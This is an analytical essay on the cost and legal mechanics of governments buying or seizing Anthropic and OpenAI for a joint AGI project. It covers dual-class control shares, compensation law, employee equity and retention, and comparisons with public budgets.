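Anthropic separates money from control much more sharply. Its prospectus describes five classes of common stock, and only Classes A and N have a claim on the company's profits or sale price. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes in more detail how the control shares work.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on money | Votes |
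|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Full | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as A | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, one share | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of other directors |
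| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The price per share would therefore be the same for A and N shares, so Amazon would receive as much per share as a member of the public, despite having no votes. N shares generally turn into A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a government that bought Amazon's stake would probably gain votes that Amazon never had. Those votes would still be subject to the 49.9 per cent limit.

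The trust has five seats, four of them filled. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects most directors, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. If no majority of the founders agrees on a vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A voters. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

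### Taking only the control shares

Porcaro suggests that a government might exploit this structure. In his hypothetical $200 million company with one class of shares, the government could gain control by taking 51 per cent for $102 million. At Anthropic, it could take only the Class T and Class F shares. Neither class has a claim on profits, so he thinks compensation might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation expected when he wrote.

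The Class F and Class T shares together give control, but they might not after a government seizure. If the government took the founders' places in the company that holds the Class F share, fewer than three founders would remain and the share would disappear after 90 days. Taking the share itself might avoid this, but a court would have to decide whether the share kept its special votes under a new owner. The Class T share has no expiry date. A government that held only that share could choose most of the directors, but the founders and employees might overrule the government.

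The President might also lack the power to seize the shares without Congress. Porcaro points to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress. A law authorizing the seizure would provide that power, but passing it would give shareholders months of warning and a chance to lobby against it.

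Compensation for the other shareholders matters most to the argument, because they own nearly all of the economic value. Porcaro thinks their claim to compensation may be surprisingly weak. The government would not have taken their shares, and Anthropic warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it does not have to maximize profit.

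*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) offers some support for his view. The government had requisitioned a steel maker's entire output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it below the market price. The Supreme Court awarded the customer nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Anthropic's other shareholders could likewise get no compensation if the government took control from the founders and the trust but left the other shares alone.

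The public benefit form gives the government less freedom than Porcaro implies, because directors must still weigh shareholders' financial interests. Delaware law also lets shareholders sue to enforce this requirement if they hold at least 2 per cent of a listed public benefit corporation or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. A warning about what independent trustees might do does not clearly cover the possibility that the government might replace them.

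The government's plans for the lab would matter too. In the case of the 51 per cent purchase, Porcaro thinks the remaining shareholders would have a better claim if the government shut the company down than if the company ran much as before. A joint project might stop selling new models, share Anthropic's research with other countries and move its staff to a new organisation, which would look much like a shutdown to shareholders. The seizure is therefore easiest to defend when the government changes little about the company, which makes it much less useful to a joint project.

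Even a successful seizure would leave the profits with the shareholders, who could expect to share in the earnings if Anthropic later built AGI under government control. A government that mainly wanted to slow development might accept that, but one that wanted the public to receive the profits would still have to buy the A and N shares or impose a tax.

Porcaro also warns that engineers might leave. This is a serious weakness, since the staff are much of what a joint project would want, and they could resign before the courts ruled. Private investors might also refuse to invest more, and a government that had taken control cheaply could then have to pay Anthropic's computing bills itself.

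### What control is worth

Porcaro expects some payment for the two shares because control of Anthropic is clearly worth something. That control is hard to price because nobody trades it separately.

Alphabet's non-voting shares trade slightly below its shares with one vote each. If a similar difference made the votes at Anthropic worth 1 per cent of the company, they would cost about $17.5 billion. But ordinary Alphabet shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so the price of their votes may be a poor guide to the price of a deciding vote.

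A control premium of 30 per cent gives a much higher figure, $525 billion. That is probably too high for the control shares, because a buyer who pays such a premium also expects to own the profits that better management would bring, and the holder of Class F owns none of those profits.

Elon Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion in February 2025 for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and its board refused. This is the closest thing to a price for control of a leading lab, but it is hard to use because the non-profit also had a claim to profits above the caps, and the bid did not separate the value of control from the value of that claim.

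A court might start with what a private buyer would pay for the shares. That could be very little if Anthropic's rules prevented the founders and the trust from selling them, since *Kimball* limits compensation to value that an owner could transfer. The founders could also claim for damage to their other shares, because the government normally has to pay when taking part of someone's property lowers the value of the rest. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $163 billion in total at the first-day close, so a 30 per cent fall would cost them $49 billion. The government could reply that the company holding Class F is legally a different owner from the founders.

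Compensation for the control shares could plausibly be tens of billions of dollars, a small part of Anthropic's market value. The total could be much higher if the court also compensated the other shareholders. Because no court has ruled on a seizure like this, governments may find the idea more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a plan. Even the threat might make investors in other companies with more than one class of shares fear the same treatment. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

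### Paying a charity

OpenAI has no Class F share, but the Foundation has special rights to appoint and replace all the directors. A government could try to take those rights and leave the Foundation its shares. But in a full buyout, the governments would have to pay the Foundation, a charity, about $260 billion for its shares, plus something for the warrant.

The Foundation is already the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and awarded about $41 million in grants that year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation has committed $1 billion in grants in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million of it. At that rate of commitments, $260 billion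 would last more than 170 years even if the Foundation earned nothing on it.

Charities also own part of Anthropic, or soon will. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $82 billion at the first-day close, into its Public Benefit Fund. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, or about $131 billion. The fund's shares, the pledged equity and the Foundation's shares total about $473 billion, nearly a sixth of the reference case. If the fund legally belongs to Anthropic, governments that bought the company would be paying themselves for the fund's shares, so they could leave those shares out of the price.

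The Foundation could contribute its OpenAI shares to the joint project without payment, which would reduce the reference case to about $2.74 trillion. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its directors might decide that a joint project would do this better than a private company. But the Foundation also funds disease research, which would lose the money from the shares. Most of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so they would be judging a deal that affected both organisations. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who spent nearly a year discussing the 2025 restructuring with OpenAI, would probably want to examine such a large gift.

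Governments could instead pay the Foundation over many years. At 4 per cent interest, thirty yearly payments of about $15 billion are worth $260 billion today. Each payment would still be roughly ten times the new commitments the Foundation currently makes in a year. A charity needs a large sum at once less than most shareholders do, so the Foundation might accept this more readily than a venture fund that has to return money to its own investors.

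Voters may still object to giving so much public money to the Foundation, whose directors they did not elect. They could reasonably ask for more say over how it spends the money, but paying the Foundation less than Microsoft for the same shares would be hard to defend. The Foundation has already given up its claim to the profits above the caps, and any further discount would leave it less money for grants.

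## Employee shares and the cost of keeping staff

Governments could buy Amazon's shares in Anthropic without disrupting the lab's work. Buying out employees is riskier because they also do that work. If they left after being paid for their shares, the lab would lose much of the value the governments had paid for.

### Options, stock units and vesting

Some employees own ordinary shares outright. Others hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed "exercise price". An option with an exercise price of $3 on a share worth $97 lets its holder make $94. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give an employee a free share if they meet certain conditions, usually staying at the company long enough.

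Vesting means earning an award by staying at the company, commonly over four years. On that schedule, an employee with 4,000 RSUs who leaves after two years keeps 2,000 shares and loses the other 2,000 units, which are unvested equity. Vested options belong to the employee, though many companies give people who leave only a few months to use them.

### What staff hold at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's final prospectus lists options on 1.774 billion shares at an average exercise price of $2.91 and 1.027 billion RSUs that employees had not yet earned, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the first-day close, the options were worth about $167 billion after subtracting the exercise price, and the RSUs were worth about $100 billion. Together they make up 15.6 per cent of the fully diluted share count.

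Staff also own shares outright. Employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). MarketWatch counted 315 million shares as free to sell that day. If those are a tenth of what staff and other insiders apart from the founders hold, the group has about 3.15 billion shares, or 17.5 per cent of the company. Some of those shares belong to people who have already left, whom the project would not need to retain.

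At the offer price, the options and RSUs averaged about $44 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but holdings vary widely. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and 600 hold more than $100 million. Fore cites a lower figure of at least 400 employees with more than $100 million. The Jerusalem Post reports in *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* that people hired as recently as 2023 have nine-figure holdings.

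The accounts show a much smaller cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic's $693 million operating loss for the first half of 2026 would have been a $1.6 billion profit without stock compensation and non-cash gifts to charity, so those two items came to about $2.3 billion. Accounting rules generally fix the cost of a stock award at its value on the day the company grants it, so most of the later rise in the share price never appears as an expense. According to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026), Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, or at least $6.4 billion a year for 5,300 people.

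OpenAI publishes much less. Its current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, when investors valued the company at $500 billion. Its stock compensation that year reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee for roughly 4,000 employees, or $6 billion in total, and it has probably hired many more people since. OpenAI's ownership figures group employees with most of its investors, so any estimate of the staff's share is partly a guess.

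*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme to donate some of their equity. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which would require about $53 billion in matching shares. Existing shares, staff awards and Amazon's notes account for about 17.7 billion of the 18 billion diluted shares, so the diluted total probably leaves out much of the match. A buyer that honoured the match might have to pay tens of billions of dollars more.

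The founders' larger pledge is not legally binding, and they have sold very little so far. Each sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing for roughly $280 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). A buyout at the first-day closing price would pay each founder about $23 billion, after which a bonus is unlikely to affect whether they stay.

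### What a buyout does to each award

An employee who owns shares receives the same price per share as any other owner. For a vested option, the buyer pays the difference between that price and the exercise price. At Anthropic's first-day close, this difference averages $94.26. Employees' Class E shares have no economic rights, so they add nothing to the cost of the buyout.

A buyer can cancel unvested equity awards, pay them out immediately as if employees had already earned them, or convert them into a promise of later payment. Buyers of private companies often convert them. When Elon Musk bought Twitter, each unvested RSU became a right to $54.20 in cash, payable on the original vesting date if the employee was still there. Some contracts also speed up vesting for anyone the new owner dismisses, which would matter if a project planned to merge two labs and cut jobs.

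Whether governments could simply cancel the awards depends on whether unvested equity is property. The Supreme Court said in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) that valid contracts are property, and an RSU agreement is a contract. But employees get the shares only if they stay, and most American employers can dismiss staff at almost any time. Employees also normally can't sell unvested awards, which weakens their claim under *Kimball*'s rule that only transferable value counts toward compensation. Their best argument is probably *Almota*, in which the Court allowed a tenant's compensation to reflect the expected renewal of its lease, even though the tenant had no legal right to renew.

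A court that accepted the claim might allow for the chance that the employee would have left anyway. Suppose $10 million vests in four equal yearly instalments, and the employee has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year. The expected payout is then about $7.7 million, before discounting for time.

The dispute might never arise if governments bought the shares and kept the company, because its contracts with staff would continue. An asset purchase is riskier for employees. The old company would still owe them shares, but these might be worth little once it no longer had its models and chips. The government could then cite *Omnia* and argue that it had taken the assets, not the employment contracts.

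### Paying twice for one researcher

A researcher might hold $20 million in vested shares and $10 million in RSUs that vest over the next four years. Before the buyout, leaving would cost them the $10 million. They also can't sell most of the $20 million yet. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's staff can sell another 35 per cent of their stock after the company publishes its 2026 results, and that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

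A cash buyout would remove those limits in a day. At 4 per cent interest, $20 million earns $800,000 a year, so the researcher would never need to work again. The total cost depends on what happens to the unvested $10 million.

| Treatment of the unvested $10 million | Paid now | Paid for staying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | $20 million | Nothing | $20 million |
| Cancelled, then replaced with a new award | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
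| Converted into cash on the same dates | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Paid at once, then replaced with a new award | $30 million | $10 million | $40 million |

Only the last line includes paying twice for the same $10 million. Conversion adds nothing to the reference case, because the diluted share count already includes unvested awards. But an award that kept the researcher before the buyout may not be enough afterwards. If it now takes $15 million to keep someone with $20 million in the bank, the project has to add $5 million to the converted award.

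If Anthropic's only unvested equity is its RSUs, worth $100 billion, and OpenAI has the same proportion of unvested equity, OpenAI's would be worth about $71 billion. If governments paid both amounts at once and then replaced them in full, they would add $171 billion to the $3 trillion. If a quarter of the options are unvested too, the extra cost would be about $243 billion.

A project would probably have to replace much less than that. Many of the awards are worth so much only because the share price has risen since the company granted them. To keep someone, the project has to beat their next best option, and a ban on private frontier training would make rival offers scarcer. Paying 1,000 important researchers $5 million a year for four years would cost $20 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the reference case. This estimate doesn't hold if their next best option is retirement or a lab in a country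 outside the project.

### Pay or mission

Anthropic's prospectus warns that many employees joined because of its safety mission. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, morale could fall and employees could leave if they feel the company isn't living up to its values. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this is modest evidence, but the warning applies directly to a change of owner. Some staff might welcome a project that could slow down when a system looked dangerous, but others might refuse to work for a government, especially one whose Department of War is already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

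Anthropic seems unsure how much its staff care about money. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has worried about AI workers putting money before mission. Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, but their answers are weak evidence because any sensible candidate knows which answer the company wants.

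The donation programme is better evidence, because employees give up something of value when they pledge shares. It suggests that many of them care about more than personal wealth, but they would not necessarily accept a low price for their equity. Someone who plans to give most of the proceeds to malaria research has a good reason to want a higher price, and the company's match increases the amount donated for each pledged share.

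OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power employees can have. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. Many were surely loyal to him or believed in the company, but his removal also endangered a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so it's hard to tell how much money motivated them. In 2025, Meta offered some researchers at rival labs packages reportedly worth $100 million or more, which some accepted and others refused.

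Anthropic's listing may soon provide better evidence of whether employees leave once they can sell their shares. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised this question on the first day of trading, but most employees have not yet had a chance to sell. If few leave during 2027, after they can sell, governments could worry less that paying cash for shares would lead staff to quit. That evidence would be imperfect, because those who stay will still own part of a growing company and work for the managers they chose.

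### Ways to keep the staff

A government could delay part of the payment for employees' vested shares and make it depend on their staying. Private buyers often ask founders to accept such terms. But in a compulsory purchase the employees already own the shares, and a court would probably not let the government attach a condition to just compensation. An unconditional delay might be lawful if the government paid interest, but it would give employees no reason to stay. Without interest, the delay would cut the price, since four yearly payments of $5 million total $20 million but are worth only about $18 million today at a 4 per cent discount rate.

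Retention bonuses avoid this legal problem because they pay for future work. They should be paid in stages, since a single large payment after two years mostly encourages people to leave once they receive it. A bonus for finishing AGI would give researchers a personal reason to hurry, which a joint project is supposed to avoid. Paying people to stay through a pause would fit the project's purpose better, although voters might find it strange to pay researchers millions of dollars a year while they aren't training models. Shares in the project would give staff a stake in its success, but could also lead them to push for faster development.

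Schneier and Sanders propose civil-service pay, under which anyone dissatisfied could leave for any remaining private lab. This is easy to defend to taxpayers, who would otherwise be giving bonuses to people the buyout had just made rich. It would also remove most of the financial pressure to race, and perhaps attract people who care more about the work than the money.

The main American civil-service pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while Anthropic's average staff cost is at least $1.2 million. Schneier and Sanders have failed labs in mind, and the collapse of those labs would probably reduce what other companies offered too. A government that bought two successful labs for $3 trillion could not count on other companies offering less.

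A generous buyout makes low salaries more workable for existing staff. Someone who has just received $20 million can afford to work for $200,000 if they believe in the project, and an extra million may not persuade them to stay if they don't. The project would have more trouble attracting new recruits, who would have no shares to sell and might have student loans, so it might end up with wealthy early employees and too few people to replace them.

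One compromise would be to follow the national laboratories that Schneier and Sanders use as a model. Contractors run nearly all of the US Department of Energy's laboratories, and most of the people who work there are not civil servants, so their pay can exceed the government scale. A joint project could do the same, paying everyone good salaries and giving staged bonuses to the few hundred people whose departure would hurt it most. Stricter pay limits would save little compared with the price of the shares. If civil-service pay saved $5 billion a year, or one six-hundredth of the purchase price, but drove away the people who understood the models, the governments might have to rebuild the labs they had bought.

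## The bill compared with public budgets

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at the reference price of $3 trillion would cost about 40 per cent of what the US federal government spent in its last fiscal year, or roughly $22,000 per American household. Retention bonuses would add little to this cost, but a different valuation method could change it a great deal.

### Three totals

The low total is the money investors put in plus a return of 10 per cent. The middle total is the reference case. The high total is based on the latest prices plus a control premium of 30 per cent, and includes SpaceX because it owns xAI.

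| Total | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Anthropic: $141 billion × 1.10 + $117.5 billion = $273 billion. OpenAI: $182 billion × 1.10 + $15 billion = $215 billion | About $490 billion |
| Middle | $1.75 trillion + $1.25 trillion | $3 trillion |
| High | ($2.18 trillion + $1.25 trillion + $1.95 trillion) × 1.30 | About $7 trillion |

OpenAI's $182 billion consists of roughly $60 billion raised by the end of 2025 and the $122 billion round of March 2026. Some of the March investors are paying in instalments, so the figure may be a little high. But Microsoft first invested in 2019, so it would ask for more than one year's return. In the United States, a buyout at the low total would probably need the owners' consent anyway.

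SpaceX and its share of the premium account for $2.5 trillion of the high total, although xAI was valued at only $250 billion in the February merger. Governments could later sell the rockets and satellites, but they would have to pay for them first. Without SpaceX, the high total is about $4.5 trillion. That figure leaves OpenAI's November valuation unchanged because OpenAI has no daily share price and, according to EconoTimes, its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November.

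### Five public budgets

The table below converts pounds and euros at the rates of 18 November 2026, and yen at an assumed 155 to the dollar.

| Government and period | Spending | Deficit | Debt | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal, fiscal 2026 | $7.40 trillion | $1.99 trillion | $32.3 trillion, 100% of GDP | $1.14 trillion |
| United Kingdom, public sector, 2025–26 | $1.80 trillion | $174 billion | About $3.8 trillion, 94% of GDP | About $163 billion, forecast for 2026–27 |
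| Germany, federal, 2026 | $576 billion | $108 billion | About $3.1 trillion for all levels of government, 64% of GDP | About $33 billion |
| Japan, central, 2026–27 | $789 billion | $191 billion | About $9.5 trillion for all levels of government, 230% of GDP | About $84 billion |
| European Union, 2026 | $209 billion | None | More than $750 billion, about 4% of GDP | Roughly $5 billion to $10 billion |

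The American spending and deficit are Treasury figures from Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). The debt is an estimate from *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits. Reuters also gives larger figures, more than $40 trillion for debt and $1.36 trillion for interest, which include money the government owes to its own funds, such as Social Security's. Borrowing from outside lenders is the relevant measure for a buyout, so the table uses the interest figure of $1.14 trillion from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, as reported in Pringle's *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (2026).

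For Britain, the spending figure comes from Financial News' *Public spending rises 5.8% to £1,365.6bn as debt interest falls* (2026), and the deficit and debt ratio come from Trading Economics' *UK Public Borrowing Slightly Below Forecasts*. The interest forecast comes from *public finances*, a guide by the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster. The German, Japanese and EU figures are plans approved in late 2025, so they leave out later changes. The Japanese debt ratio is the IMF's measure for 2025.

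The next table divides each total by one year's spending.

| Government | Low total | Reference case | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.07 years | 0.4 years | 0.95 years |
| United Kingdom | 0.3 years | 1.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Germany, federal | 0.85 years | 5.2 years | 12 years |
| Japan, central | 0.6 years | 3.8 years | 8.9 years |
| European Union | 2.3 years | 14 years | 33 years |

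This comparison understates public spending in Germany and Japan, where states, cities and social insurance funds do much of it. Even so, only the United States could plausibly buy both labs alone at the reference price. Britain would take about 17 years to borrow $3 trillion at last year's rate. The EU could not normally borrow for such a purchase, because its treaties require a balanced budget. Its existing debt comes mostly from special schemes such as the pandemic recovery fund.

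### One purchase, many years of interest

Comparing the price of the labs with a year's public spending makes the purchase look less affordable than it is, because governments would buy the labs only once, whereas they pay for pensions every year. If they borrowed the money, the yearly cost would be the interest.

Interest on $3 trillion at 4.5 per cent would cost $135 billion a year. That is about 12 per cent of what the US government pays in interest and less than 2 per cent of federal spending. CRFB estimates that federal interest costs rose by about $125 billion in fiscal 2026 without any buyout. At the same rate, the low total would cost $22 billion a year and the high total $315 billion.

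A rate of 4.5 per cent is slightly optimistic. The American government was paying 5.06 per cent on ten-year bonds in early December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026). At that rate, yearly interest on $3 trillion is $152 billion.

These sums cover only the interest. Repaying the $3 trillion at 4.5 per cent interest, in equal instalments over thirty years, would cost about $184 billion a year. If the United States borrowed to pay the interest too, the debt from the purchase would grow to about $4.7 trillion in ten years. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects that federal debt will rise from about 100 per cent of GDP to 120 per cent by 2036, even without the buyout. The buyout would raise the 2036 figure to about 130 per cent.

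The recorded deficit in the first year would depend partly on accounting rules. American budgets normally count a cash purchase of shares as spending. If the United States paid the whole $3 trillion in one year, its deficit would be about $5 trillion, or 15 per cent of GDP, slightly above the pandemic peak in 2020. But when Congress authorised the bank rescue in 2008, it told budget officials to record each investment at its expected lifetime cost, with an allowance for market risk. Under that rule, shares bought at a fair price would add little to the recorded deficit, though the Treasury would still have to borrow all the cash.

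Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing makes an exception for financial assets. Britain's "investment rule" uses a measure of debt that subtracts assets such as shares, so a purchase at market price should not break it at first, but a later fall in the shares' value could. Interest on the borrowing would count immediately against Britain's other main rule, which requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending.

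### What the governments would still own

The day after a purchase at market price, the governments would owe $3 trillion more and own companies worth $3 trillion. If they could sell the companies later for the same amount, the net cost would be the interest minus any profits in the meantime.

The two labs currently have no profits to subtract. If their third-quarter operating losses continued for a year, they would total about $57 billion, or about $190 billion with the interest added. Some of the losses are accounting charges that use no cash, but OpenAI also spends cash on chips and servers that doesn't immediately count as a loss.

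Spending on computing would continue after the purchase. The $190 billion already counts it, because the operating losses include the computing that the labs use. But customers pay the two labs nearly $120 billion a year at current rates, and if the project stopped selling models for safety reasons, governments would have to replace most of that revenue.

Training larger models would require far more. Forethought's note suggests that investing even $1 trillion in a single project might be politically difficult, "let alone $10T". A $3 trillion buyout would cost three times that $1 trillion before the project had trained anything.

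In the high total, $1.6 trillion of the price is a control premium, which a government could not recover by later selling its shares on the stock market because ordinary investors would not pay it. The rest of the value would depend on what the project did. If it kept earning what investors expect, the shares would keep their value. If it sold access so cheaply that expected profits halved, the shares would lose about $1.5 trillion in value. If it stopped training for good and the labs kept only a fifth of their value, like the imaginary lab in the discussion of compensation, the governments would have lost $2.4 trillion.

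The value could also rise, because one organisation with a legal monopoly could charge more than two labs competing with each other and with Google, and it would not need to outspend them. A government that counted on this increase would have a strong reason to keep prices high, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of sharing the benefits of AGI widely.

The loss in the accounts is not always a loss to the public. If the project gave up $100 billion of profit by charging less, its customers would have $100 billion more. A slower and safer project might also be worth paying for. American road-safety officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, cutting every American's risk of death by one in a thousand is worth about $4.4 trillion, well above the $2.4 trillion loss. No one knows whether a buyout would reduce the risk by that much, and ordinary regulation might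 achieve some of that reduction for far less money.

### Taxes on the sellers

The government would recover some of the money through tax. The two labs raised about $455 billion from investors, so at a price of $3 trillion their past and present owners would have gained about $2.5 trillion. American individuals pay up to 23.8 per cent in federal tax on gains from shares they have held for more than a year, and companies such as Microsoft pay 21 per cent. Employees generally pay income tax of up to 37 per cent on stock units.

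Many owners would owe no US tax on their gains. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, pension funds are mostly exempt, and foreign investors such as SoftBank do not usually owe American tax on gains from shares. If the Treasury taxed half the gains at an average of 23 per cent, it would receive about $290 billion, nearly a tenth of the price. It would receive about $190 billion if a third of the gains were taxable, and about $430 billion if three-quarters were.

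The net benefit to the budget is smaller, because many owners would have sold and paid tax eventually. A buyout would mostly collect that tax earlier, though it would also tax people who planned to hold their shares until death, when American law eliminates the taxable gain. If the purchase were compulsory, some owners might try to postpone the tax under a rule for people who buy similar property to replace what the government takes.

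Governments would also lose the corporation tax that successful private labs would have paid. Suppose a private lab would have made $100 billion a year before tax and paid $21 billion to the Treasury. If the government owned the lab, it would receive the full $100 billion but be only $79 billion better off. An estimate of the project's profits should therefore use the after-tax figure, even if the project itself is exempt from tax.

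### Who pays what share

The only detailed proposal for dividing the cost comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's note. In his plan, founding members invest in proportion to their ownership shares, other buyers join in stages, and countries that keep the project's rules receive the last 10 per cent free. The project hires the labs instead of buying them, so applying these shares to a buyout extends his proposal.

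| Group | Share | Part of $3 trillion | Yearly interest at 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $1.56 trillion | $70 billion |
| Eight other founding members | 15% | $0.45 trillion | $20 billion |
| Later buyers | 23% | $0.69 trillion | $31 billion |
| Free shares for other countries | 10% | $0.30 trillion, with nobody to pay it | $14 billion |

If the paying members covered the missing $300 billion in proportion to their shares, the American contribution would rise to $1.73 trillion. Timing is a harder problem, because the labs' owners would want their money at the start and the later buyers might take years to arrive. If the founding members had to advance the full amount, the United States would pay about $2.33 trillion and the other eight $0.67 trillion. The United States would then be relying on later buyers to pay today's price for shares that might be worth much less by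 then.

The other eight founding members are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill does not divide the 15 per cent among them. If they split it roughly in proportion to their economies, Germany would pay about €97 billion, almost exactly what its federal government planned to borrow in the main budget for 2026. Britain would pay about £68 billion, half of what it borrowed last year. If the founders had to advance the whole price, Britain's share would be about £102 billion.

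Britain could afford the £68 billion buyout as a single payment, but it has little room for the interest. Its ten-year borrowing cost was about 5.2 per cent in late November, compared with 3.28 per cent for Germany, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). At that rate, Britain would pay about £3.5 billion a year in interest. This would use nearly a quarter of the £15 billion margin that HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) leaves against the rule on day-to-day spending in 2029–30. Hall-Strutt (2026), in *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, already describes the margin as small compared with the risks to the forecast.

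Taxes would make the split less equal than it looks. Nearly all the tax revenue from sellers' gains would go to the United States, where most of the taxable owners live. Collecting $290 billion in tax would reduce the net American payment from $1.56 trillion to $1.27 trillion, while Germany and Britain would get almost nothing back. Germany and Britain could reasonably ask for a larger share of the project or a smaller part of the bill.

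### The bank rescue and the pandemic

Governments have spent similar sums before. The main American bank rescue programme of 2008 was authorised to spend $700 billion and paid out about $443 billion. The pandemic relief laws provided about $4.6 trillion. The shares below use American GDP at the time.

| Outlay | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue programme, from 2008 | $443 billion | About 3% |
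| Pandemic relief laws, 2020 and 2021 | About $4.6 trillion | About 21% |
| Buyout, low total | $490 billion | 1.5% |
| Buyout, American part of the reference case | $1.56 trillion | 4.8% |
| Buyout, reference case | $3 trillion | 9.3% |
| Buyout, high total | $7 trillion | 22% |

Relative to the size of the economy, the reference case is therefore about three times the bank rescue and less than half the pandemic relief. The IMF counted nearly $17 trillion of pandemic support worldwide by late 2021, including loans and guarantees.

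The bank rescue is the better comparison, because the government received shares or a claim to repayment in return for its money. The CBO later put the programme's net cost at about $31 billion. The investments in banks made a profit, and most of the overall loss came from help for carmakers, the insurer AIG and homeowners. Britain did worse, losing about £10 billion, before counting interest, on the £45.5 billion it put into Royal Bank of Scotland. It sold its last shares in 2025.

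In 2008 governments bought after a crash, when hardly anyone else would, whereas a buyout in December 2026 would mean paying close to a record price for Anthropic. Pandemic spending bought almost nothing that governments could sell later, so a buyout should leave them with more sellable assets for the same borrowing. But voters could see hospitals filling and shops closing in 2020, and a danger that most of them have never experienced would probably be a much weaker argument for spending $3 trillion.

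Borrowing was also far cheaper in 2020. The American government could borrow for ten years at about 0.7 per cent that summer, so interest on $3 trillion would have been about $21 billion a year. Its debt was about the size of its economy then, as it is now. Adding $3 trillion today would raise the debt from 100 to 109 per cent of GDP, above the 1946 record of 106 per cent. Adding only the American part would raise it to about 105 per cent.

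### Selling the bonds

The American government already borrows about $2 trillion a year. Its deficit in October 2026 was $409 billion, although Pringle notes that this included some payments due on 1 November. The Treasury has been buying back long-term bonds and borrowing for shorter periods instead. This lowers its costs for now, but it will have to refinance more debt at higher rates if rates rise. Paying for the labs with short-term debt would add to that risk.

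More borrowing usually raises the rate on all new government debt. The CBO's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP adds about 0.02 points to interest rates. If the United States borrowed the full $3 trillion, rates would rise by about 0.19 points. That would eventually add about $60 billion a year to the interest on the existing $32.3 trillion of debt, as the Treasury replaced maturing bonds. Including this increase, the buyout would cost about $195 billion a year instead of $135 billion.

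The effect could be smaller, because a buyout gives investors $3 trillion to reinvest. Pandemic relief paid for food, rent and wages, whereas buying shares does not itself use up goods or labour. It leaves private investors as a whole with fewer shares and more government bonds. But people who chose to own an AI company may not want bonds. They would probably buy other shares, and bond yields would have to rise until someone was willing to hold the extra $3 trillion of bonds.

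A sudden announcement could do more damage than the rule of thumb implies. In September 2022, after the British government proposed about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, its thirty-year borrowing rate rose by more than a percentage point within days. Governments could reduce this risk by spreading the borrowing over several years, though this is harder if the owners want cash at once.

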